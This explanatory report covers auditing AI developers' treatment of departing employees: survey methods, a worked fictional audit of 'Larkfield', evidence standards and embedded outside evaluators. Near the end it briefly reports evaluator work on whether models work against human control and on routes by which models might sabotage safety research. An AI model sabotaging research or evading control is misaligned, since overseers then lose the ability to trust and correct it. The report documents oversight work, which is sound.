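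| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% |

Leaving out questions about the worker's team and supervisor, by contrast, brought no significant increase in reports.

Boudreau and colleagues made two checks on whether garbling had produced false reports. About 9% of the workers who heard the explanation got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When all of those workers' answers were counted as "no", the effects were still large. The researchers also asked everyone a sensitive question without garbling, about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. Both groups answered it similarly, so the explanation hadn't simply made people readier to complain. These checks don't prove that each extra report was true, and garbling would equally protect a worker who wanted to damage a supervisor.

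*Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (2025) describes the same team's plan for a larger test with 5,377 workers. The test compares forcing 20% of answers with forcing 1%, and includes questions about fatal accidents reported in newspapers, which should reveal false answers. According to the plan, two further surveys had reproduced the main result.

### Would it work for 60 leavers?

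With 60 leavers, the noise can hide how many were pressured. Suppose six were pressured, all 60 reply, and the software has a 20% chance of changing each "no" to a "yes". Northgate would expect about 17 recorded "yes" answers, but the total could easily be anything from 11 to 23 by chance. If nobody had been pressured, the total would be about 12 and could easily be anything from 6 to 18. A total of 17 would therefore be consistent with either six people having been pressured or none.

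The software can instead fix the number of forced answers in advance, as Boudreau and colleagues did in groups of ten. If it forces exactly 12 of the 60, a total of 17 means at least five people really said "yes". This gives a much better estimate but protects people less if the answers leak, because anyone who learned the total and the number of forced answers would know that at least five leavers had complained, and could start guessing which.

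Also, about 11 of the leavers who weren't pressured would have a "yes" beside their names that they never gave, and someone with $1.2 million of equity might reasonably object.

The more serious limit is that an auditor can't follow up on a garbled "yes". Boudreau and colleagues couldn't ask workers in the garbled group whether they had used the company's complaint channels, because many of the "yes" answers weren't real. An auditor of exits would learn roughly how many people had been warned but couldn't ask them for the email. Interviews are better for a single developer with a few dozen leavers. A garbled survey makes more sense for several hundred people, such as everyone who left in the past five years or the combined leavers of several developers. It could then show whether interviews are missing a lot of pressure.

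### Protecting the people who talk

A report can identify a leaver without naming them. If the safety team lost two people last year, "a former safety researcher told us" narrows the source to two people, and the company may already know which one complained. The auditor should avoid reporting results for groups of fewer than five leavers, and should show each person any passage based on their account before the company sees it.

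If an auditor quotes an email that a leaver shared, human resources can search its sent mail for the sentence and may identify the leaver. It's safer to quote the same email from the export that the company has already supplied. Requests for records can also expose a leaver. If Northgate interviews Ruth on Monday and requests her file on Tuesday, the company can guess what she said. Northgate should request the files of everyone in the sample at once, before the interviews begin.

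The auditor can't promise leavers complete confidentiality, because a court could order it to hand over its notes. It should tell them this before the interview. It can keep names separate from the notes and destroy the key linking them when the audit ends, unless the law requires it to keep the records.

Equity is harder to protect because the company can act on it long after the audit. If the company leaves Ruth off the list for the next tender offer, she may never learn why. The written release should forbid this, but the auditor also needs a way to detect it. Northgate can ask the company for the list of former staff invited to the next sale, with their selling limits and the reason for each exclusion, and compare it with what leavers say in the later interview. Northgate should request the whole list, for the same reason that it requests everyone's files.

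Even if a company never retaliates, leavers with a lot of equity have a reason to play down problems, because an unflattering report could lower the value of their shares.

### Coached and aggrieved witnesses

Managers can still influence leavers, though they can't gather them for a briefing as they can with factory workers. A former manager might mention the audit and a possible consulting contract in the same phone call. The auditor should ask each leaver early on whether anyone from the company has contacted them about the audit. If three leavers describe their exits in the same unusual phrases, the auditor should ask where the phrases came from.

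Critics can also coach each other. Leavers often stay in touch in group chats, and some may be preparing a lawsuit together. The auditor should interview people one at a time and ask what they have read and whom they have talked to. Someone who has followed the OpenAI story closely may sincerely remember a warning in words that came from Vox's reporting.

The FAA study suggests that people who complain about a former employer aren't always bitter about how they left, though companies will often say they are. Some will be, particularly after a dismissal. But of the 50 women interviewed by phone, 44 said they would consider working for the agency again. Only six would not, so at least three of the nine who complained of sex discrimination would consider returning.

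## How should conflicting evidence be turned into a finding?

After interviews and record searches, an auditor will often have accounts that contradict each other. Suppose Northgate has finished both at Larkfield, another invented AI developer, where fourteen people left in the past year and all agreed to talk.

Larkfield's separation template gives leavers 21 days to sign and doesn't mention equity. Judith, the head of human resources, told Northgate that nobody at the company had ever linked equity to signing. But three leavers reported warnings about their units:

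- Owen left in February. He said that Martin, who runs the exit meetings, told him people who don't sign can have trouble selling their units. He kept no notes.
- Farida left in June. She said Martin told her by phone that she might lose her units if she didn't sign by Friday. That afternoon he emailed her: "As discussed, please send this back by Friday so there are no problems on the equity side."
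- Lena left in July. She said human resources had told her she could lose her units, but she couldn't remember when or in what words.

Of the other 11, nine never asked about their units or for more time. Two did ask, and they reported no warning.

Farida's email partly confirms her account. It shows that Martin had spoken to her, wanted the agreement well before the 21 days were up, and connected the date with her equity. But he may have meant only that the paperwork would go more smoothly.

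### The rules financial auditors use

American auditors of listed companies follow the PCAOB's *AS 1105* when they weigh evidence. Many other countries use ISA 500, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), or a local edition of it. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes one such edition, *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025).

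Under both standards, an auditor can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind. If four of Judith's colleagues repeated her denial, Northgate would have five denials from people with the same interest and perhaps the same lack of knowledge.

Asking staff is never enough by itself, and that rule applies to Judith's denial too. The FRC says that asking people may uncover an error but ordinarily can't establish that there are none, so her denial can't support a clean finding. If she had admitted the warnings, Northgate could have relied on her much more heavily.

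Evidence also has to be relevant to the question. Larkfield's template is an original document and nobody doubts that it is genuine, but it is evidence only of the written terms, and Northgate's question is about a phone call and a meeting.

The two standards rank sources in almost the same way. Both generally treat evidence as more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable outsider rather than from inside the company, when auditors obtain it directly rather than second-hand, and when it is an original rather than a copy. The FRC adds that a written record made at the time is more reliable than a later spoken account. Martin's email to Farida therefore outranks what either of them now remembers, and would also outrank a summary of exits that human resources wrote for the auditor.

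These are only generalisations, and the FRC warns that an outsider may know too little to be reliable. The US Government Accountability Office's (GAO's) *Requirements* on evidence, written for auditors of public programmes, deal more directly with interviews. GAO considers testimony more reliable when people can speak freely, have no bias and know the subject at first hand. Judith wasn't on the call with Farida. Martin was, but he and Farida both have something to gain from their versions of it.

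Auditors also have to be careful with outside evidence that reaches them through the company. Suppose Judith forwards two thank-you emails from leavers as proof that Larkfield treats people well. According to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), American auditors must evaluate whether such material is reliable in audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. They find out how the company received and kept it, and either test whether anyone has changed it or test the company's controls over it. Northgate can test for changes by asking the two leavers for their own copies. It should also check Farida's email by comparing her copy with the one on Larkfield's mail server.

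A spoken warning about equity closely resembles a side agreement in financial auditing. A company might record a sale under an ordinary contract while secretly promising the customer that they can return the goods. The contract wouldn't show such a promise, so the FRC suggests asking the customer to confirm that none was made. Similarly, the leaver can confirm whether they heard the warning.

ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, is being revised, but auditors will go on using the existing text until at least 2029. IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) gives 15 December 2026 as the deadline for comments on the draft, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) puts the final version in the last quarter of 2027. According to a consultation paper from Australia's standard-setter, AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026),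 the new version would apply only to accounts for periods beginning about 18 months or more after its approval. The draft would require auditors to evaluate the reliability of evidence, not just consider it, by looking at accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility.

Under a companion draft, auditors should not favour evidence that supports management or leave out evidence that contradicts it. For fraud, the IAASB has already adopted a rule that auditors must not favour evidence on either side, according to its *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025). At Northgate, an auditor would therefore look as hard for leavers whom Martin reassured as for those he frightened.

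### Resolving the conflict at Larkfield

When one source contradicts another, both standards require the auditor to do the further work needed to resolve the conflict and to consider whether it affects the rest of the audit. Northgate can't side with Judith just because she is senior, or with the leavers just because there are three of them.

It first tests the innocent reading of Martin's email. Without explaining why, it asks the team that runs the equity plan whether they need a signed separation agreement before they can update a leaver's record. They don't, because the software updates the record on the last day of work. Signing by Friday would therefore not have spared Farida any "problems on the equity side", although Martin may have sincerely believed it would.

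Martin remembers the call and says he told Farida only that it would be simpler to finish everything together. The phone log records an 11-minute call 40 minutes before the email. This confirms they spoke, which neither disputes, but not what he said.

Northgate then asks Owen whether he told anyone about the warning at the time. Owen had emailed his manager that evening, and the IT department finds the message: "HR says I may struggle to sell my units if I don't sign this week. Is that true?" The manager forwarded it to Judith, who replied, "I'll have a word with Martin."

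This exchange is Owen's version of what Martin said, so it doesn't establish Martin's exact words. But Owen wrote it within hours, four months before Farida's call and long before anyone at Larkfield had heard of an audit. It also shows that Judith knew about a warning she later said had never happened.

After seeing the email, Judith says she had forgotten it and that she did speak to Martin. He doesn't remember the conversation, and neither has a note of it. She may simply have forgotten a two-line reply, but Northgate should now recheck anything else it accepted on her word, such as her list of past template versions.

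Lena's account weakens under closer questioning. She had read about OpenAI, and the week before her exit meeting, Farida had described Martin's call in a group chat. Martin may well have given Lena the same warning, but Northgate can't tell which parts of her account came from him and which came from Farida, so it keeps the account on file and gives it no weight.

A search of Martin's sent mail for reassuring messages finds one. He wrote "take the full 21 days" to one of the two other leavers who had asked for more time, so he did not warn everyone who hesitated.

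### How much does a second report add?

If Northgate had found none of these emails and had to rely on the interviews, it could still estimate how much to change its view in response to each report.

Before the interviews, Northgate thinks there is a 20% chance that Larkfield has a practice of warning leavers who hesitate to sign. It assumes that if the practice exists, a leaver who hesitated would report a warning half the time. If it doesn't exist, a leaver who hesitated would still report a warning 5% of the time, because of a misunderstanding, a faulty memory or spite.

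Suppose 20 of 100 companies like Larkfield have the practice, and an auditor interviews one leaver from each of the 100. Ten of the 20 leavers from companies with the practice report a warning, as do four of the 80 from the other companies. Ten of the 14 reports therefore come from companies with the practice, so one report raises the chance that a company has it from 20% to about 71%.

Northgate now interviews a second leaver at each of those 14 companies. Five of the ten second leavers at companies with the practice report a warning, compared with an average of 0.2 of the four at the others. If both leavers from a company report a warning, the chance that it has the practice is therefore 5 ÷ 5.2, or about 96%.

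The second report adds this much only if it is independent, meaning that a mistake by the first leaver would not make the second more likely to make the same mistake. If both are repeating the same news story about OpenAI, the second leaver will report a warning whether or not Larkfield has the practice. All 14 companies then produce a second report, and the chance stays at 71%.

Lena falls in between, because she talked to Farida but also had her own exit meeting. If someone in her position would report a warning 80% of the time when the practice exists and 40% when it doesn't, her report would raise the chance that it exists from 71% to 83%. Northgate could equally defend counting her report this way or ignoring it.

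Leavers who report no warning also affect the estimate. If two leavers both hesitated, and the first reports a warning but the second doesn't, the chance falls from 71% to 57%. At Larkfield, Owen and Farida reported warnings and two other people who hesitated did not, so the chance is about 87%, leaving Lena out.

The answer depends heavily on how Northgate defines the practice. If Northgate had been testing whether Larkfield warns every leaver, the nine who never asked anything would also count as evidence against the practice, and the chance would fall to about 2%. Northgate should therefore write down the practice it is testing before the interviews, since a definition written afterwards can be made to fit the reports. It had a good reason to focus on leavers who hesitate, because OpenAI's human resources staff sent their warnings when leavers hesitated.

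All of these inputs are judgements. There are no published figures for how often people leaving AI developers report warnings that did or did not happen, and reasonable auditors would choose different ones:

| Starting chance | Reports a warning if the practice exists | Reports a warning if it doesn't | Chance after one report | Chance after two independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 5% | 71% | 96% |
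| 5% | 50% | 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% | 38% | 61% |

An auditor who suspects that leavers often make false reports would need more than two reports. Northgate shouldn't print "87%" in its report, because readers would take it for a measurement. The calculation is more useful for deciding whether to keep investigating. At 71%, an auditor who accused the company would be wrong about three times in ten, so one uncorroborated report justifies searching the mailboxes but not publishing the accusation.

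### Four grades of finding

Northgate has good evidence that Martin warned two people, but the finding also has to include how far the company was responsible. Courts have had to make similar distinctions in much more serious cases.

Gutman, a professor at the Florida Institute of Technology, quotes the US Supreme Court's test for company-wide job discrimination. The government had to prove more than "isolated" or "sporadic" acts and show that discrimination was probably the company's standard operating procedure. In housing cases, according to the Department of Justice's *A Pattern Or Practice Of Discrimination*, courts look for a regular practice, but the government doesn't have to prove that the defendant always discriminates or that many people suffered.

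European human rights law also considers tolerance. According to legalblog.ie's *ECHR Complaint Admission*, a state can be responsible for a practice when similar breaches are numerous or connected enough to form a pattern and superiors who know about them do nothing. This can apply even if only junior officials tolerate the breaches and their seniors sometimes step in. The European Court of Human Rights applied the test to wartime abuses in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025). Those abuses are comparable to an exit meeting only in that both raise the question of who was responsible.

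For departures, an auditor can turn these distinctions into four grades:

| Grade | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Not shown | The evidence doesn't establish that the act happened. The auditor must add how hard they looked and what they could not see. |
| Isolated act | Reliable evidence that it happened, such as an email or two independent accounts, with no sign that superiors knew and let it continue |
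| Tolerated practice | Similar acts on more than one occasion, plus evidence that someone with the authority to stop them knew, or ignored clear signs, and didn't |
| Directed practice | A script, template, training session or instruction from someone with authority over exits, plus evidence that staff followed it |

OpenAI's old threat to departing employees' equity would fairly clearly count as a directed practice, because the company put it in its standard letter and repeated it in its replies to them.

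The Larkfield case is a tolerated practice. Martin gave two similar warnings, and Judith knew about the first one four months before the second. The same person gave both warnings to people who were hesitating over the same document, and his manager had promised to deal with it in between, though a stricter auditor might still call two warnings isolated acts. The finding can't be raised to "directed", because Northgate found no instruction, and Martin told at least one person to take all 21 days.

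Some cases don't fit the grades well. If Martin had warned six people and Judith had no way of knowing, calling the warnings "isolated" would understate what happened, and calling them "tolerated" would be unfair to her. Northgate should then grade them as isolated to one employee, state that he warned six people, and report the lack of supervision as a separate weakness.

### Writing the finding

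GAO suggests building a finding from up to four parts, which are the criteria (what should have happened), the condition (what did happen), the cause and the effect. At Larkfield, the criteria come from the company's own template. A finding might read:

> Larkfield's agreement gives leavers 21 days to sign and does not make equity depend on signing. In February and June, a member of human resources told two of the 14 leavers that delay could affect their units or their ability to sell them. Our evidence for one warning is an email the leaver wrote that evening. For the other, it is the leaver's account and an ambiguous email from the company. The head of human resources knew of the first warning, and we found no record of any action before the second. We grade this a tolerated practice. We found no instruction to give such warnings. The company's exit script has no answer to questions about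 equity, which probably contributed to the warnings. Both leavers told us they signed without seeing a lawyer because of the warning.

Northgate leaves Lena out of the count. If it mentions her account at all, it should describe it as "a third account that we could not separate from the others", so that nobody reads the finding as three independent reports. A company with 14 leavers can easily work out who the two were, so Northgate should also show those two the passage first.

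A finding of "not shown" needs the same care. An auditor could write "We found no evidence of equity warnings" after interviewing everyone under a written release and reading every email, or after asking only Judith. A better version would be: "All 14 leavers were free to talk to us and none reported a warning. We also read Martin's emails to them, but he made nine calls and there is no record of what was said."

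### When practice is better than the text

An auditor should give a company credit for treating departing employees better than its documents require, but the finding should make clear that this treatment is the company's practice and not something employees have a right to.

Suppose another developer's agreement gives leavers seven days. Of its 40 leavers in 18 months, nine asked for more time, and the signing records confirm that all nine got at least two extra weeks. The company would like Northgate to write that "leavers get as long as they need". Northgate could write instead:

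> The agreement gives leavers seven days to sign. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the company granted all nine requests for more time that we found. The other 31 leavers did not ask, and we don't know how many knew they could. The company can stop granting extensions at any time without changing its documents. We recommend that it write a longer period into the agreement.

The 31 matter because people tend to believe what they read in a contract, as did the tenants who paid for repairs that were their landlord's responsibility. An extension that the company gives only on request doesn't help a leaver who assumes the deadline is fixed.

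Promises about the future are harder to verify. The FRC accepts that an auditor may find little direct evidence of what management intends. It suggests looking at whether management has carried out its stated intentions in the past, why it chose a course of action and whether it is able to follow it. For a promise not to enforce a clause, the auditor should look at how the company has treated its critics. If it has had no critics, the auditor should report that the company made the promise, without concluding that it will keep it.

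### Four objections from the company

Companies often argue that unhappy leavers are over-represented among those who talk to an auditor. This doesn't apply at Larkfield, where all 14 leavers took part. When only some leavers reply, the objection is a good reason to distrust a percentage, and under both standards an auditor can't apply results from specially chosen cases to everyone else. But it doesn't show that a particular event didn't happen. The wording of Martin's email is the same however Farida feels about Larkfield.

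Some leavers may also be unhappy because of the warning, so discounting everyone with a grievance would exclude the best witnesses. It's fairer to test an angry leaver's account on details that records can check, such as the date of a call or who was in the meeting. If those details are wrong, Northgate can raise its estimate of false reports from 5% to 20%, and one report then raises its confidence only to 38%. Martin and Judith also have an interest, so their accounts need the same checks.

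Memories shift after a dispute, which is a serious weakness in interviews. Someone who has spent a year arguing with a former employer may turn "it could get complicated" into "they threatened to take my equity". The auditor can partly correct for this by giving most weight to what people wrote before the dispute began, which is why Owen's email counts for more than his interview. Where there is no such record, the finding should give the gist of a warning and not quote exact words. It also helps to ask what the leaver did next. If they cancelled a lawyer's appointment an hour after a call, the date of the cancellation doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The company's witnesses have been through the same dispute, so their memories may have shifted too.

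Larkfield could fairly object that one manager is not the company, and the grade of isolated act exists for this reason. If Judith had corrected Martin in February and written to Owen that his units were safe, Northgate would have to treat the June call as the act of an employee who ignored an instruction. There is no evidence that she did either. Martin also runs every exit meeting, so his answer about equity is effectively the company's answer to departing employees.

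An absence of complaints can be strong evidence that a practice doesn't exist, though critics of the company may argue that it proves nothing. It proves very little if the people who left are afraid to talk or have promised not to. Suppose the chance that the practice exists starts at 20%, former employees would report a real warning only 10% of the time, and the rate of false reports is 5%. If ten of them report nothing, the chance falls only to 13%. If they would report a real warning half the time, because the company has signed a release and the auditor has asked each of them directly, ten reporting nothing would lower the chance to about 0.04%.

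That second figure is too optimistic, since it assumes that the ten decide independently whether to speak and that the 50% is right. But the difference between the two figures is real, and it depends on whether leavers were free to answer.

A company that wants credit for having no complaints should therefore make it safe to complain. If it refuses to sign the release, the auditor can count the refusal itself as evidence, as the FRC allows when management refuses to provide a statement. The European Court of Human Rights likewise drew inferences from the limited access that independent monitors had. A refusal doesn't prove that the company threatened anyone, since lawyers can have routine reasons for it. The grade would still be "not shown", and the auditor would give the reason, which is that the company would not let its former employees talk to the auditor.

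## Who can obtain this evidence, and has anyone done so?

Larkfield let Northgate talk to everyone who had left and search its mail. A real developer could refuse, because outside auditors have no general right to see how a company treats people who leave. A regulator or a court can force a company to produce records in an investigation or a lawsuit. Everyone else needs the company's permission or must rely on what people who have left choose to share.

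### Files about people

For each leaver, an auditor of exits needs only a code in place of the name, the team, the deadline the company stated, any request for more time, the reply, and the dates of the final text and the signature. The company can black out the rest of the file, which can contain medical notes, immigration papers, performance reviews and complaints from colleagues. In a small team even a date can identify someone, so the company can give the number of days between events instead.

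The company blacks out the files itself, so it might hide something relevant, by accident or on purpose. The auditor can choose eight of 40 files at random and compare them with the originals at the company's office, without taking copies. If the company had hidden relevant passages in ten of the 40, there is about a 92% chance that the eight would include at least one of those ten.

Former employees can also get some of the records themselves. In Britain and the EU, people can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, and it normally has a month to reply. For someone who left Google DeepMind in London, the reply could include messages in which human resources discussed their exit, although the company may withhold legal advice and details about other people. In California, former employees can ask for a copy of their personnel records, which the employer must provide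 within 30 days. This right is narrower and may not cover emails between human resources and the legal department.

A leaver who makes such a request reveals their interest to the company, but nobody stands out if all the leavers in an audit make one in the same week.

### Letters between the company and its lawyers

Legal privilege lets a company keep confidential legal advice secret. In the United States, a company that shows the advice to an outsider usually loses that protection, and a former employee who later sued could then demand to read it. A company may therefore have a good reason not to show an auditor its lawyers' memo on signing deadlines.

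But privilege protects the discussion, not the facts behind it. Suppose a lawyer advised human resources about Ruth's request for two more weeks. Northgate can't read the advice, but the company can still disclose that she asked, when it refused, and that it consulted a lawyer in between.

A company might also disclose counts instead of the letters' contents, for example that its lawyers wrote to 11 former employees in two years and that four of the letters relied on a non-disparagement clause. The auditor can check those numbers against the enforcement log and confirmation from the law firms. To judge how frightening a letter was, the auditor needs the recipient's copy.

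### An auditor the company picked

The choice of auditor is harder to fix. A company can hire a lenient auditor, narrow the questions, or end the contract. Listed companies also choose their financial auditors, but the law requires the audit and sets rules on independence. Nothing similar exists for outside evaluators of AI developers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

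Funding is part of the problem. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). It aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

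Some critics think the relationship is too close regardless of who pays. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. In an audit of exits, such ties might also make former employees reluctant to speak openly if they suspect that the interviewer is friends with their old manager.

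The best available substitute is to publish the terms and every refusal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a workable version. OpenAI is not paying Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, for the six-week pilot, but it covers computing costs and provides desks and devices. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

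An auditor of exits could copy nearly all of this and add a rule about equity. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Former employees often hold equity in the company they left, so an auditor that hires them should keep anyone with equity in the audited company off the audit.

### Who has looked so far

No outside audit of how an AI developer treats departing employees has become public. The nearest thing is Vox's 2024 reporting on OpenAI, which used documents and emails and did not need the company's permission. But Vox heard from people who were willing to contact a journalist, so its cases can't show what percentage of departing employees had similar experiences.

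The official inquiries have produced less evidence. The SEC could have compelled OpenAI to hand over its records but has announced no action, and Senator Grassley's questions have led to no published files. Britain's solicitors' regulator has read law firms' files on non-disclosure agreements, so regulators can do this work where they have authority over whoever keeps the files.

### What the published ratings measure

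The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, is the best-known public rating of AI developers. On whistleblowing, its reviewers consider whether a company has published its policy, how good the policy is, and what the press has reported about the company's treatment of people who speak up. They also use a questionnaire that companies fill in themselves. In the July 2025 questionnaire (Future of Life Institute, 2025), OpenAI described in its own words which outside groups had tested its models.

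In the December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai got Ds, and Alibaba got a D−. These grades combine whistleblowing with many other subjects, from risk assessment to plans for controlling very advanced systems, so they are weak evidence of what happens in an exit meeting.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, began a campaign in July 2025 for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. At the time, OpenAI was the only leading developer that had published its full policy. Anthropic has since published one. The campaign also wants companies to publish evidence of how well their reporting systems work, which would show more about their practices than the policies do. But that evidence would mostly concern complaints by current staff, and a company could run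 its hotline well while giving departing employees seven days to sign their exit agreements.

Ruth's old employer could do well in both exercises by publishing a model policy, with an outside hotline and a ban on retaliation, without changing any of the exit practices she experienced. Raters could narrow this gap in the evidence with little effort by asking every company for the same few figures, such as the number of employees who left last year, the median number of days they took to sign, the share of extension requests granted, and the number of legal letters sent to former staff. The companies would still be reporting on themselves, but a false number is easier to catch than a vague assurance because a former employee may have an email that contradicts it.

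### What evaluators inside the companies may look at

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators are the outsiders best placed to notice how a developer treats its staff, but the published terms of their work mainly cover models.

| Arrangement | Main subject | Talking to staff | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and safeguards | Anthropic encourages staff to speak as they would to colleagues | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them |
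| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Freely with pre-approved staff only | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Not covered in the published terms | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

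METR may be able to get this evidence from Anthropic. In the September essay that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave embedded evaluators the job of verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments". Anthropic's main safety policy includes a promise not to use non-disparagement clauses to discourage safety concerns, so METR could reasonably ask to see signed separation agreements. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic's examples of what it won't share are customer data, privileged legal material and the internal design of its models. These don't include personnel records, though Anthropic may well object to sharing them.

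In October, METR published a review of the risk of harmful behaviour by Anthropic's models, and in November an assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Neither was about exit practices, but both are useful to an exit auditor because of how METR dealt with secrets.

In METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An exit auditor could do the same. For instance, it could report that its finding on deadlines rests on 40 signing records, while its finding on legal letters rests partly on 11 letters it may not quote.

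Redactions can change a conclusion. 春夏冬 reports that in October METR recommended that Anthropic publish four pieces of withheld information. The withheld material included past examples of worrying behaviour and how the monitoring responded. After reading it, METR thought two routes by which models might sabotage safety research were riskier than the public version suggested.

OpenAI's arrangements are further from personnel practice. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes four groups working on model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and all four areas listed in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concern model behaviour.

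Apollo Research also accepted a rule that would badly weaken an audit of exits. According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This is fairly sensible for technical matters, since an engineer can misremember how a test worked and the company can correct the mistake. In an audit of exits, though, the company would be asked to confirm accusations against itself. Under this rule, Northgate could still have published Owen's warning, because he emailed his manager about it that evening. But if Farida had received no email after her call with Martin, Northgate would have needed Larkfield's confirmation to publish her account. Apollo Research may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

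If an employee who isn't pre-approved contacts the evaluator Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

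EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo Research complained in early December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite answer even about the models.

There is a decent argument for widening the evaluators' remit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that for many risks, a company's rules and working habits matter as much as its model. Those rules and habits surely include whether staff can report a broken safeguard without losing their equity. Interviews are already an accepted tool. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR relied partly on interviews with key employees, though it asked them about models, not contracts.

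### What rules ask of companies in practice

Most of the law on exits regulates contract wording or gives an individual a right to sue. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to addressing how a company behaves. Companies can choose to sign it as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the provisions on staff, and Meta refused to sign.

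Signatories to that chapter promise to promote a healthy "risk culture", and the chapter lists signs of one. Reminding workers of the whistleblower policy every year takes only paperwork. Other signs are harder to fake, such as anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and internal channels that people use. Another is that the company doesn't retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks from its models. Retaliation includes dismissal, legal action and indirect harm.

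Excluding a former employee from tender offers could plausibly count as indirect harm. But the Code has no specific rule on equity, signing deadlines or secret agreements. Its ban on retaliation protects reports to the authorities, so it would not cover Ruth's podcast interview. The Code's signs of a healthy culture are examples, so a company has some room to choose how to demonstrate one.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive is stronger for leavers on two points. It expressly covers people whose jobs have ended, and a contract can't waive its protection. If a leaver shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. The directive covers reports of AI Act breaches, but it doesn't apply in Britain, where most of Google DeepMind's affected staff work.

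California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who work on serious safety risks an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. It doesn't set terms for departures.

### The case against opening the files

A company could reasonably object that leavers never agreed to let strangers read about them. Data that outsiders collect can also be stolen. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, including a failed attempt to reach internal data. METR believes nobody got any sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. The auditor can reduce this risk by reading files at the company's office and taking away only the coded table. It can also ask leavers for permission before opening any file the table doesn't cover.

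Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. At $300 an hour, the 165 hours of interviews for 60 leavers would cost roughly $50,000, and the work on records might double that. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in outside evaluation over five years. For a developer with 50 staff and four leavers a year, a full audit would be excessive, and a few phone calls by someone independent would probably be enough.

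Commercial secrecy is an even weaker reason to withhold this evidence. Anthropic keeps the design of its models from METR partly because evaluators also work with its competitors, and a leak could be very damaging. A list of signing dates would be of little use to a competitor. OpenAI is already letting Transluce read the raw reasoning of an unreleased model, which is far more valuable than such a list.

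A finding that a company tolerated threats to leavers' equity would be excellent evidence for any leaver who wanted to sue, so the company's lawyers will advise against commissioning an audit. The auditor can offer to delay publication. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). In an audit of exits, the company could use that time to release people from old agreements and confirm their equity in writing, which would help leavers more than a quick report. It could also use the time to work out who had talked to the auditor, so the auditor should remove identifying details before sending the draft.

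Companies also worry that an auditor with wide access will go looking for grievances. Any firm with 200 leavers has some who are furious about a bonus or a bad manager, and an auditor free to pursue everything will find plenty to report. The auditor and the company can prevent this by agreeing in advance on the questions, the period and the definition of a bad practice, and the auditor can then ask everyone the same questions.

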